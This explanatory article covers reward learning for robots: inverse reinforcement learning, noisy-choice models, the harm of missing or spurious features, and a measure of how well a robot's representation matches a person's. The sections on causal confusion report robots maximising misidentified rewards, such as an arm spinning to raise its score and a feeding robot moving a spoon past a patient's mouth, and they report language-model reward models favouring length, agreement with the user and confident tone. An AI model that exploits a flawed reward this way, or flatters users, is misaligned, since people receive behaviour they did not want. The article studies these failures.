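# Learning People's Representations Before Their Rewards

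## Rewards, features and how behaviour becomes evidence

Reward learning is the part of robotics and machine learning in which a machine learns what a person wants. Engineers often steer a robot by giving it a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and having it search for the behaviour with the highest score. For many everyday tasks, nobody can write this rule down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and several other things. Abbeel and Ng were both competent drivers, but did not believe they could state how much weight to give each one. But people can show a robot what they want, push its arm when it goes wrong, or say which of two attempts they prefer. Reward learning uses that behaviour to infer a reward function that would explain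 it.

Suppose a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. One person wants the mug to go well around the laptop. Another doesn't mind the direct route as long as the mug stays low, where a spill would do less harm. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) use this scene as their main example in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, and they taught a real arm to do tasks of this kind.

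### The reward as a weighted sum

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here, it consists of the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the mug and the laptop. A *trajectory*, written $\tau$, is a sequence of states, with or without the actions the robot took between them. The raw state contains many numbers that people don't care about in themselves, such as the angle of the fourth joint.

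A *feature* is a function that takes a state or a trajectory and returns one number for one aspect of it that people care about, such as the mug's horizontal distance from the laptop or its height above the table. The *representation* is the whole map from raw states, or from sensor readings, to the quantities on which the reward depends. Those quantities may be a set of named features or an embedding, which is a vector that a neural network produces and whose separate dimensions need not have a meaning. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) assume that people have representations too, and that someone judging how a robot carries a mug attends to only part of what they see.

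A *reward function* scores states or trajectories by how much the person wants them. The classic form is linear:

$$R(\tau) = \theta \cdot \phi(\tau) = \theta_1\phi_1(\tau) + \theta_2\phi_2(\tau) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(\tau)$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the list of $k$ feature values, each summed over the trajectory's states, and $\theta$ is a list of $k$ weights. A positive weight means that the person wants more of the feature, and a negative one means that they want less. The size of the weight shows how strong the preference is, but only relative to the feature's units, which is why Bobu and Wiggert's group normalise their features before fitting any weights.

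This example uses two features, laptop distance and height, both scaled so that their totals lie between 0 and 1, and compares only trajectories with the same number of steps. A wide path scores 0.8 on distance and 0.3 on height. A direct path scores 0.3 on each. The first person has weights of 4 on distance and −1 on height, so the wide path is worth $4 \times 0.8 - 0.3 = 2.9$ to them and the direct path 0.9. The second person has weights of 0.5 and −4, so the wide path is worth −0.8 to them and the direct path −1.05. Both people prefer the wide path, but the second prefers it only slightly, by 0.25 compared with 2 for the first.

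### Behaviour as a choice among options

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for the reward behind demonstrated behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the set of all reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. This set is large, and it includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because any behaviour is optimal under that reward. Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose from the set, picking the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

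Abbeel and Ng found a way around the ambiguity. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a robot whose average feature totals match the expert's earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm searches for behaviour whose totals come close to the expert's. The number of demonstrations that suffices for their guarantee grows slightly faster than the number of features, so fewer demonstrations suffice when the list of features is short. Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm may never recover the true weights. The robot can copy the expert in the same setting without them, but at a different table, with the laptop somewhere else, it needs them to work out what to do.

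There is also the problem that people are imperfect demonstrators. A hand slips, or the arm is heavy, and the mug passes closer to the laptop than its owner would like. The standard answer is to treat a demonstration as a noisy choice. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model the probability that a person demonstrates trajectory $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')}}$$

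where the sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory that the person could have demonstrated (with continuous motion it becomes an integral). The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ says how reliably the person's behaviour follows their reward function. Add to the two paths above a middle one, with a distance of 0.55 and the same height, which is worth 1.9 to the first person. With $\beta = 1$ this person demonstrates the wide path about 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the direct one 9%. With $\beta = 3$ the wide path takes 95%. At $\beta = 0$ all three are equally likely and a demonstration carries no information about the reward.

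*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this family of choice models to 1920s psychology and to economics. In IRL, the exponential form came from a different argument. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that many probability distributions over paths reproduce the average feature totals of the demonstrations. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the match requires and has the form above with $\beta$ fixed at 1. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (August 2026) still teaches this method as a standard approach to IRL. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the same formula from the idea of a person who settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a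 lower $\beta$.

The robot fits the weights by making the demonstrations as probable as possible. At each step, it subtracts the average feature totals predicted under the current weights from the average totals in the demonstrations, then moves the weights in the direction of the difference. With both weights at zero, the three paths are equally probable and the predicted average distance is 0.55. If the first person's demonstrations average 0.69, the weight on distance rises to 4, where the predicted average is also 0.69. The weight on height stays at zero because all three paths have the same height, so the robot can't learn from these demonstrations that this person wants the mug low.

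Demonstrations take effort, and often it is easier for a person to watch two trajectories and pick one. The usual model for that is the *Bradley-Terry* model, which is the Boltzmann model with only two options:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}}$$

The probability of choosing each path depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The wide and direct paths differ only in laptop distance, by 0.5. With a weight of 4 and $\beta = 1$, the rewards differ by 2, so the first person picks the wide path with probability $e^2/(1+e^2)$, about 0.88. The second person, whose weight on distance is 0.5, picks it with probability 0.56, close to chance.

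One answer therefore gives the robot little information. Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, equally likely at first: either the weight on distance is 4, or it is 0 and the person picks at random. If the person chooses the wide path once, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to about 64%. Five such choices raise it to about 94%. If we ignore noise, each answer divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out the part where the rejected path would have scored higher. The robot can learn only about features on which the two paths differ. Jeon and his co-authors illustrate this with a small grid world containing a rug and a goal. When both paths end at the goal, the robot can learn about the rug from the answer, but not whether the person cares about the goal.

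Jeon and colleagues showed that many other kinds of input fit the same scheme, as long as we can specify the options the person was choosing from. When someone pushes the arm away from the laptop, the options are all the pushes they could have given, each of which corresponds to a deformed version of the robot's path. Switching the robot off is a choice between letting it carry on and having it stop where it is. In a comparison, the robot knows exactly which two trajectories the person saw, but for a demonstration or a push it has to assume the set of options, and a wrong assumption can distort the inferred reward.

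The assumed value of the rationality parameter $\beta$ can also be wrong. In the formulas, $\beta$ and $\theta$ appear only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other changes no prediction. A learner therefore has to fix one of them or set the scale of the reward in some other way. Once the scale is fixed, $\beta$ determines how much the robot infers from each input. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from theory and experiment, that setting $\beta$ too high is particularly harmful, because a robot that expects near-perfect demonstrations mistakes a clumsy path for a deliberate one. Estimating $\beta$ from the person's behaviour avoids much of this harm. The paper also reports that a noisy-rational model with a fitted $\beta$ can approximate many known systematic biases in human choice, which gives some support to this often-criticised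 model.

### Where the features come from

So far, we have assumed that the robot already has a set of features to measure. There are three main ways to supply them.

In the oldest approach, a designer lists the features. Ng and Russell's linear method, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and Ziebart's method all take this list as given. Abbeel and Ng's examples for driving include whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. The best worked example is Ziebart's study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, which used over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 drivers. The researchers described each route by 22 counts, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and the kinds of turn, and learned one weight for each. On some 7,400 trips held out for testing, the route the model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Always predicting the fastest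 route gave 72.4%. Other learning methods scored between 75.3% and 77.7%, so once the list was fixed, the choice of learning method changed the result by only a few percentage points.

Feature lists for robot arms grow quickly. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a task very close to the mug example, in which a robot must hold a cup upright without moving it above electronics. The robot used about 95 yes-or-no features, including binned distances to objects, binned orientations of the gripper and whether an object was electronic. If the designer had not foreseen that the last feature would matter and had left it out, the robot could not have represented the preference about electronics, however many demonstrations it received.

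From about 2015 researchers began to use neural networks to learn the features while fitting the reward, an approach called deep IRL. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept Ziebart's probability model but replaced the weighted sum with a network. The training signal, which passes back through all the layers, is the difference between how often the demonstrator visits each state and how often the model predicts those visits. Their basic version still took prepared features as input, but an extended version, with layers that process neighbouring grid cells together, took the raw grid. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, applied the idea to physical robots. One robot learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack, with no hand-specified features in the cost (the reward with its sign reversed).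 The researchers had to add two constraints on the learned function to make up for the structure that hand-made features normally provide. If the final layer of such a network is linear, one can read that layer's weights as $\theta$ and everything before it as $\phi$, and the network fits both at once from the same demonstrations. According to Bobu and Wiggert's group, this approach needs large and varied data, because a flexible network can fit the same few demonstrations with many different functions.

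The third way is to have people teach the features directly, through *representation input*, which need not reveal what the person wants done. A person might move the arm steadily away from the laptop to show what "distance from the laptop" means (a feature trace), or say which of several trajectories are alike (a similarity judgment). The second person in the example, who barely minds the laptop, could teach the distance feature as well as the first. *Task input*, such as demonstrations, corrections and preferences between trajectories, is meant to teach the whole reward. The robot asks for it only after learning the features, when it has just a handful of weights left to learn.

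Both factors in $R = \theta \cdot \phi$ are then initially unknown, and task input gives information only about their product. Doubling a feature and halving its weight leaves every reward unchanged. More generally, applying any invertible linear map to the features and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the predicted demonstrations and choices the same. Under these models, even unlimited task input would not reveal which features the person has in mind. A robot can still try to learn $\phi$ and $\theta$ together from what people do and accept whatever split the fitting procedure produces, or it can learn $\phi$ from input designed for that purpose and use the demonstrations only for $\theta$.

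## What goes wrong when features are missing or spurious

The reward a robot learns depends on its features, however well it fits their weights. If a feature the person cares about is missing, the robot has no good explanation of what the person did. The robot may also have a spurious feature, which only correlates in the data with something the person cares about, and then several explanations fit equally well.

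### A missing feature

The first person in the mug example has weights of 4 on laptop distance and −1 on height, but this time the robot's list contains only height and path length. The arm sets off on a direct path and the person pushes it away from the laptop. Because of how the joints move, the push also lifts the mug. If the push raises the path's laptop distance from 0.3 to 0.7, its height from 0.3 to 0.5 and its length from 0.4 to 0.45, the person gains 1.6 on distance and loses 0.2 on height. They don't mind the extra length, so the push leaves them 1.4 better off.

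A common rule for learning from corrections changes each weight in proportion to how much the push changed that feature:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\big(\phi(\tau_{\text{pushed}}) - \phi(\tau_{\text{robot}})\big)$$

With a step size of $\alpha = 5$ and starting weights of 0 on height and −1 on length, the weight on height rises to 1 and the weight on length to −0.75. The robot's learned reward now favors height, although this person prefers the mug low. The calculation leaves out the change they wanted, which was 0.4 on laptop distance. At a table with no laptop, the robot will now lift the mug for no reason, and each further push of this kind will increase the error.

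*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows the same problem with a robot arm. The robot's only feature was distance from the table. When a person pushed the arm to keep a cup upright, the usual update changed the weight on table distance, and the arm's path began to oscillate.

Keeping a full probability distribution over the weights does not prevent this, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another and scales their probabilities to add up to 100%. If every hypothesis explains the push badly, the least bad one still becomes more probable.

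### Noticing that something is missing

Bobu and Bajcsy's group use a low estimate of the rationality parameter $\beta$ as a warning sign. They set the length of the weight vector to 1 to fix the scale, and estimate $\beta$ together with the weights. If some set of weights ranks the person's behaviour near the top of the available options, a high $\beta$ fits best. If no weights do, a $\beta$ near zero fits best, and the model treats the person as choosing almost at random.

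Suppose there are five paths. Four combine a height of 0.2 or 0.8 with a length of 0.2 or 0.8, and the fifth curves around the laptop and has a value of 0.5 on both. If the person demonstrates the low, short path, weights that penalise height and length equally explain it well, and that path's probability rises from 20% at $\beta = 0$ to 96% at $\beta = 10$. If the person demonstrates the path around the laptop, no weights on height and length can explain it, because its reward is always the average of the other four, so some other path always scores higher. With the same weights as before, its probability falls from 20% at $\beta = 0$ to about 1% at $\beta = 10$. The best estimate of $\beta$ is therefore zero, whatever the weights.

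Bobu and colleagues tried this with 12 people, who guided a seven-jointed arm as it carried a coffee cup from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to a table. The robot had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers computed a probability for each combination of 19 weight vectors and nine values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100, using 1,500 sampled trajectories to represent everything the person could have done.

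When people were asked to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high $\beta$ on the correct weights. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their bodies, a feature the robot lacked, the probability spread across all the weights and concentrated at the lowest values of $\beta$. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot confidently inferred that those paths were meant to avoid the laptop. So $\beta$ can stay high despite a missing feature if a known feature varies with it.

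Corrections carry an extra clue, because pushing takes effort. The robot can compare the person's push $u$ with $u^*$, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ measures how much the person minds effort. Suppose a push of size 1 straight up would have raised the mug enough, but the person pushed mostly sideways with size 5. The difference in the brackets is then $5^2 - 1^2 = 24$. A person who did want the mug higher might have pushed slightly off course with size 1.2, which gives a difference of $1.2^2 - 1^2 = 0.44$ and an estimate about 55 times as high. The researchers ran this calculation separately for each known feature, because people often disturb several at once. The robot uses earlier corrections whose purpose the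 researchers knew to turn the estimate into a probability that its features explain the push. The lower that probability, the more it scales down the weight update.

Twelve new participants then corrected the arm under the usual update and under the one that estimates $\beta$. The robot lacked the relevant feature in two of the four tasks. In those two, estimating $\beta$ brought the robot's path significantly closer to the intended one (p = 0.001). In the other two, the study detected no difference between the methods. Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections, when the robot estimated $\beta$ (p = 0.0046). But they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because a robot that discounts a push avoids learning something false about height but still learns nothing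 about the laptop. The robot can use the estimate to decide when to stop and ask, but not to work out which feature to ask about.

A low estimate of $\beta$ may also just mean that the person is clumsy. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of human behaviour. In one test, they asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot could measure. The best path by that measure drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration didn't clearly pick out the right weights, but pooling all 12 did. In the original body-avoidance test, pooling instead moved even more of the probability to the lowest values of $\beta$. Repeated demonstrations can therefore help to separate the two causes, but they aren't guaranteed to. If a heavy arm sags in the same way every time, the robot gets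 a consistent pattern that its features don't explain, just as it would if a feature were missing.

The method also weakens as the reward model becomes more flexible. With three features and 19 sets of weights, a lot of behaviour has no good explanation. A neural network can fit almost any single demonstration, so $\beta$ stays high even when the explanation is wrong.

### A spurious feature

Now suppose the robot measures two features, distance from the laptop and how upright the cup is, but the person cares only about the laptop. In this kitchen, passing close to the laptop forces the arm to twist its wrist, which tilts the cup, so the two features rise and fall together. In each path the robot compares, both features have the same value, either 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

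The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), written as (distance, uprightness), all give the paths rewards of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6. They therefore predict the same choices with the same probabilities, so no demonstration or comparison in this kitchen can distinguish them. Estimating $\beta$ doesn't help either, because all three explain the person's behaviour equally well. The fitting procedure from the previous section starts both weights at zero and changes them by equal amounts, so they end up equal even though the person cares about only one of the features.

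In a new room the arm has more space, and a path can score high on one feature and low on the other. One path scores 0.9 on distance and 0.3 on uprightness, and another scores 0.3 on distance and 0.9 on uprightness.

| Weights | Reward of the distant, tilted path | Reward of the close, upright path | Probability of choosing the distant path ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.8 | 0.6 | 77% |
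| (0, 2) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 23% |
| (1, 1) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 50% |

A robot with weights of (0, 2) made no mistakes in the kitchen, but here it passes close to the laptop while carrying a mug perfectly upright.

A few comparisons in the new room expose the problem. If the three sets of weights start out equally likely and the person picks the distant path five times there, the probability of (2, 0) rises from 33% to 89%, whereas a thousand more comparisons in the old kitchen would have left it at 33%.

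### Causal confusion in learned rewards

Researchers call reliance on such correlations *causal confusion*. Tien, He and colleagues studied it systematically in simulation in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). In their three main tasks, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon, and a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. The researchers trained an expert on each task's known true reward, mixed varying amounts of random actions into its behaviour, and used the true reward to label pairs of the resulting trajectories. They then fitted a small neural network to these comparisons and trained a new robot to maximise the network's output.

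The table shows how often that robot succeeded, with the reward network's accuracy on held-out comparisons in brackets.

| Task | Trained on the true reward | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 82.7% | 4.0% (93.9%) | 5.3% (96.2%) | 10.0% (96.6%) |
| Feeding | 99.0% | 5.7% (89.1%) | 43.7% (96.0%) | 60.3% (97.6%) |
| Scratching | 97.0% | 0.0% (86.9%) | 0.3% (91.8%) | 1.3% (92.8%) |

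The learned rewards scored the failing behaviour higher than the successful behaviour, so poor training of the new robot can't explain these failures. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failing arm 45.0 and the arm trained on the true reward 3.4. The failing arm had learned to fold up and spin very fast. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the comparisons, and the robot could increase its score by spinning far faster than anything in the data. The held-out comparisons could not reveal this problem because they came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training data.

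The feeding robot made a subtler mistake. Nearly every trajectory in the data approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant, but the network had learned the wrong function of it. Deleting irrelevant inputs drastically improved performance in the reaching task but did not solve this problem.

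Tien and colleagues also tested what happens when relevant information is missing. In a separate version of the feeding task, where the baseline was much better than in the table, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network had all the relevant information. Hiding the information about the food reduced success to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The network had put too much weight on the distance to the mouth and had also started using a joint angle unrelated to the true reward. Missing and spurious features are therefore linked, because a learner that lacks a real feature relies more on whatever correlates with it.

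Larger networks did not reliably help. Performance improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task with the largest dataset. One comparison may explain this: a network with three layers of 256 units matched the true reward more closely than a smaller one on the states in the training data, but less closely on the states the robot visited while maximising the learned reward. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network produced a robot that could scratch the itch. Performance rose sharply when the researchers gave the network one extra input, a feature that recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratch.

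These experiments date from 2022 and used tiny networks by today's standards. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, also in simulation. A robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube was always red. The standard preference model, trained on 1,000 comparisons, scored 98% on new pairs with the same colours and 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. With camera images and 500 comparisons, it scored 83% and 17%. A model that relied entirely on colour would score zero after the swap, so the image-based model was relying on colour heavily.

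Reward models for language models, which learn from people's comparisons to score written answers, are far larger networks but show similar problems. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between the length of an answer and its score, including for models whose training was meant to remove length bias. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of suppressing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people did favour the longer answer. It also lists other cues that reward models pick up, such as agreement with the user, a confident tone and the position of an answer, and warns that suppressing one cue can shift training pressure onto another. These results show that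 the failure persists in large networks, but not whether it shrinks as the networks grow.

### What more data can fix

More data from the same source doesn't help if the features are perfectly correlated, as in the kitchen. If the correlation is imperfect, more data does help, but slowly, because only the cases that break the pattern show the features' separate effects. In ordinary regression, when two features have a correlation of 0.9, it takes about five times as much data to estimate their separate weights as precisely as if they were uncorrelated. At 0.99, it takes about 50 times as much.

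Learning a reward from a fixed set of features assumes that the set includes every feature the person cares about. If distance from the laptop is missing and height correlates with it, more data makes the robot more certain of a wrong weight on height.

Hwang's group varied the amount of data. They trained one model on two tasks, picking up the larger cube and placing the larger cube in a bin. The larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task. Increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised the standard model's accuracy after the colour swap from 57% to 69% for picking. For placing, accuracy rose from 67% to 82% at 1,000 comparisons, then fell to 77%. Hwang and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, which fits placing better than picking, where accuracy was still rising.

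The combined dataset contained large cubes of both colours, but this did not break the link between colour and preference. The model also received a description of the task, so the rule "red for picking, blue for placing" still fitted every comparison. Variety has to break the correlation within each situation that the model can tell apart. Here, some of the picking comparisons would need to include a large blue cube.

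In a preliminary experiment, Tien's group tried to find such cases by collecting data on the robot's own behaviour. This seems a natural approach because a robot that maximises a wrong reward soon ends up in the situations where the reward is wrong. Over 50 rounds, they added comparisons involving ten new trajectories from the latest robot and kept training both the reward and the robot. The reward network's test error stayed very low, yet the robot still performed poorly. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that new situations do not automatically repair a learned reward.

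A more direct approach is to construct the missing comparisons. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) does this with *ties*, pairs of options that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature. In the mug example, a tie would be two paths with the same laptop distance and uprightness values of 0.3 and 0.9. Weights of (2, 0) correctly give these paths equal rewards, while (1, 1) puts them 0.6 apart and (0, 2) puts them 1.2 apart. Training on the tie, with each path marked as the winner half the time, pushes the weight on uprightness towards zero. The kitchen data fix the sum of the two weights at 2, so adding the tie leaves only (2, 0). Training on a tie has no effect if the model already gives both options the same reward, so Moya and colleagues select the ties they predict will have the most effect. In their experiments, which include large language models, these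 ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

Someone can construct such a tie only if they already suspect uprightness. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) starts instead from the features that matter. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, and the method creates pairs that differ in one of those qualities, along with ties that keep all of them the same. This raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%. The added examples still depend on a judgment about which features matter, although a language model makes it.

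Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, claim that this judgment isn't always necessary. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a learner can recover the non-spurious factors even without a stand-in for the spurious ones. No method could do this with the kitchen data alone, because all three sets of weights predict the same choices there. The guarantee must therefore rest on assumptions that exclude such cases, and those assumptions may not hold for a particular set of human preferences.

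## When a robot's representation matches a person's

In the kitchen and at the table, the robot went wrong because it used different features from the person. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a review of over 100 robotics papers by Bobu and colleagues, proposes a way to measure how far apart two sets of features are.

### A formula for the match

The person and the robot never observe quite the same thing. The robot receives joint angles and camera images, written $o_R$, while the person sees the scene with their own eyes, written $o_H$. Each turns these observations into a representation, $\phi_R(o_R)$ for the robot and $\phi_H(o_H)$ for the person. The alignment of the two is

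$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \left\| F^{\top}\phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \right\|^2 - \lambda \cdot \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The sum runs over every situation $s$ that the robot and the person might face. The matrix $F$ estimates each of the person's numbers as a weighted sum of the robot's numbers. The first term adds up the squared errors of the best such matrix. The second subtracts a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each dimension of the robot's representation. Higher scores are better, and no score is above zero.

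Bobu and colleagues built the formula from four requirements. The representation should capture everything about the task that the person cares about, and the error term measures this. It should leave out irrelevant content, so the formula includes a penalty on the number of dimensions. The person's representation should be easy to recover from the robot's, because the robot needs labels from people to learn the translation and each label takes someone's time. A neural network could translate between very different representations but might need many labels, so the formula only allows a linear map. Finally, people should be able to understand the representation. The formula has no term for this. Bobu and colleagues argue that a good translation mostly meets this requirement already, since the robot can show people example situations labeled with the translated feature values, though people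 still have to be able to make sense of the translation.

The linear map also suits the linear rewards of the first section, because changing the weights can compensate for a linear change in the features. If $F^{\top}\phi_R$ equals $\phi_H$ in every situation, weighting the robot's features by $F\theta$ gives exactly the person's reward.

Suppose the person cares about distance from the laptop, $x_1$, and height, $x_2$. The robot may also measure the room's brightness, $x_3$, and the mug's colour, $x_4$. Each feature is either below average (−1) or above average (1), all 16 combinations occur once, and $\lambda$ is 1.

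| Robot's representation | Squared error | Dimensions | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 + x_2,\ x_1 - x_2)$ | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| $(x_1, x_3)$ | 16 | 2 | −18 |
| $(x_1 + 2x_2)$ | 16 | 1 | −17 |

The sum and difference in the first row match the person's features perfectly, even though they look nothing like them, because half their total is $x_1$ and half their difference is $x_2$. The robot with all four measurements can also recover both features, but it doesn't need two of the measurements. The robot with only distance and brightness has no information about height, so its best guess is the average, zero, which is wrong by 1 in each of the 16 situations.

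The last row shows why easy recovery is a separate requirement from completeness. The single number $x_1 + 2x_2$ can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and each value corresponds to exactly one combination of distance and height, so no information is lost. But a linear map can't recover distance and height from that number, and the representation scores no better than $x_1$ alone would. With a linear reward, this robot could only learn to favor higher or lower values of $x_1 + 2x_2$.

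### Problems with the formula

The most serious difficulty is that nobody can observe $\phi_H$. The robot can ask people to put numbers on their features, but Bobu and Peng warned in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) that people are notoriously imprecise at this. When Bobu and colleagues used the formula to rescore two earlier sets of robot experiments, they took the "true" human features as known and set $\lambda$ to 0.0001. Feature sets that experts had taught on a real robot matched the human ones better than the raw state did, but the advantage shrank when the features were noisy. Laboratory studies often do something similar, measuring a robot's error in predicting known features. In a home, the true features aren't known, and they may change between tasks if people plan with simplified models, or construals, that leave out different things each time.

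Counting dimensions is also a crude way to measure irrelevance. Room brightness adds one $\lambda$ to the robot's penalty, and so does cup uprightness when the person cares only about the laptop. But brightness does little harm because it is unrelated to laptop distance, whereas in the kitchen the robot could shift all of distance's weight to uprightness. Bobu and Peng expect such related features to be common in practice, and add that a representation meant for many tasks will always contain features irrelevant to the task at hand.

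A representation can also include irrelevant content without incurring the penalty. In $(x_1 + 0.1x_3,\ x_2)$, the distance feature includes some brightness. The total error is only about 0.16, so the score is −2.16, well above the −4 of the robot with four separate measurements. But only the robot with separate measurements can give brightness a weight of zero.

The designer has to choose $\lambda$, and a poor choice can reverse the ranking. Leaving out height lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ and adds 16 to the error, so for any $\lambda$ greater than 16 the formula ranks a robot that can't measure height above one that can. This threshold also depends on how many situations we count, because the error is a sum over situations and the penalty is not.

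The units of the person's features affect the measure, but the units of the robot's features don't, since $F$ can rescale them. If we express height in centimetres instead of metres, squared errors in height become 10,000 times as large. Scaling each feature by how much the person cares about it would be one remedy, but the measure would then depend on the weights the robot is supposed to learn afterwards, and not on the representation alone. For the first person in the mug example, with weights of 4 on distance and −1 on height, an error in distance would count 16 times as much as an equal error in height.

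Every situation also counts equally. An error of ten centimetres in laptop distance adds the same amount whether the mug is across the room or about to pass over the keyboard. In practice an engineer can test only a sample of situations, and the measured error depends heavily on which ones are in it. In the kitchen, a robot that measured only uprightness would have recovered distance with zero error, but the same map from uprightness to distance is off by 0.6 on each of the two paths in the new room.

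A close match isn't always what we want. The robot may see a useful tool that is hidden from the person, and the formula penalizes its representation for the extra dimension. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in such cases the robot could teach the person about what it has seen, so that they share a representation.

Finding the best $\phi_R$ would mean searching through all possible functions of the robot's observations. Bobu and colleagues call this intractable and list their lack of a practical solution as a limitation. They defend the formula as a standard for judging approximate methods and as a link to existing research on compressing representations. I think the first use is more convincing, provided that evaluators also report their choices of scale, $\lambda$ and test situations.

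### Four kinds of representation

Bobu and colleagues use the requirements to compare four kinds of representation. Three appeared in the first section: raw observations, sets of named features, and embeddings. The fourth is a graph, which stores objects such as "mug" and "table" as points and relations such as "on top of" as links between them.

| Kind | Complete? | Number of dimensions | Easy to recover the person's features? | Can people understand it? | Where people's effort goes |
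|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Yes, if the sensors pick up enough | Very large | No | No | Supplying large, varied task data |
| Feature set | Only if nobody forgot a feature | One per feature | Yes if complete, less so as the list grows | Yes | Listing or teaching features |
| Embedding | Depends on the training; more likely with human supervision | Small, set by the designer | Yes if it captured the right information | Sometimes, by the designer | Designing training tasks or supervising the embedding |
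| Graph | Only if nobody forgot an object or relation | Grows with objects and, faster, with relations | Yes if complete and small | Yes | Building and maintaining the graph |

A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers. They encode the mug's distance from the laptop, but a linear map will rarely recover it. A graph has a milder version of the same problem, because each pair of objects may need a relation, and 10 objects form 45 pairs while 20 form 190.

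Embeddings vary most in how well they match a person's representation. Engineers often train them without any human input, for instance by having a network compress an image and reconstruct it. That task doesn't depend on what the person cares about, so the embedding may retain details of the wallpaper but omit the distance between the mug and the laptop. Human supervision makes the embedding more likely to retain the relevant information. The designer's choice of training task can also help. Bobu and colleagues cite an experiment by Tucker, Zhou and Shah in which embeddings trained on both human task data and tasks that need no human input were up to 60% better aligned than raw observations.

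They conclude that, in general, more structure gives better alignment and requires more effort from people. But most of the table is their interpretation of the literature. They found only a few papers that measured alignment in any form, and none of those included graphs.

### Shared features and shared values

A robot can match a person's representation perfectly and still learn the wrong reward. The two people in the mug example use the same features, laptop distance and height, but the first person weights them 4 and −1, and the second weights them 0.5 and −4. Suppose path A scores 0.8 on laptop distance and 0.6 on height, and path B scores 0.3 on both. The first person's reward is 2.6 for path A and 0.9 for path B, so they prefer A. The second person's reward is −2.0 for A and −1.05 for B, so they prefer B. A robot that measures distance and height has the same representation alignment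 with both people, but if it learns its weights from the first, it will choose path A for the second and carry their coffee too high.

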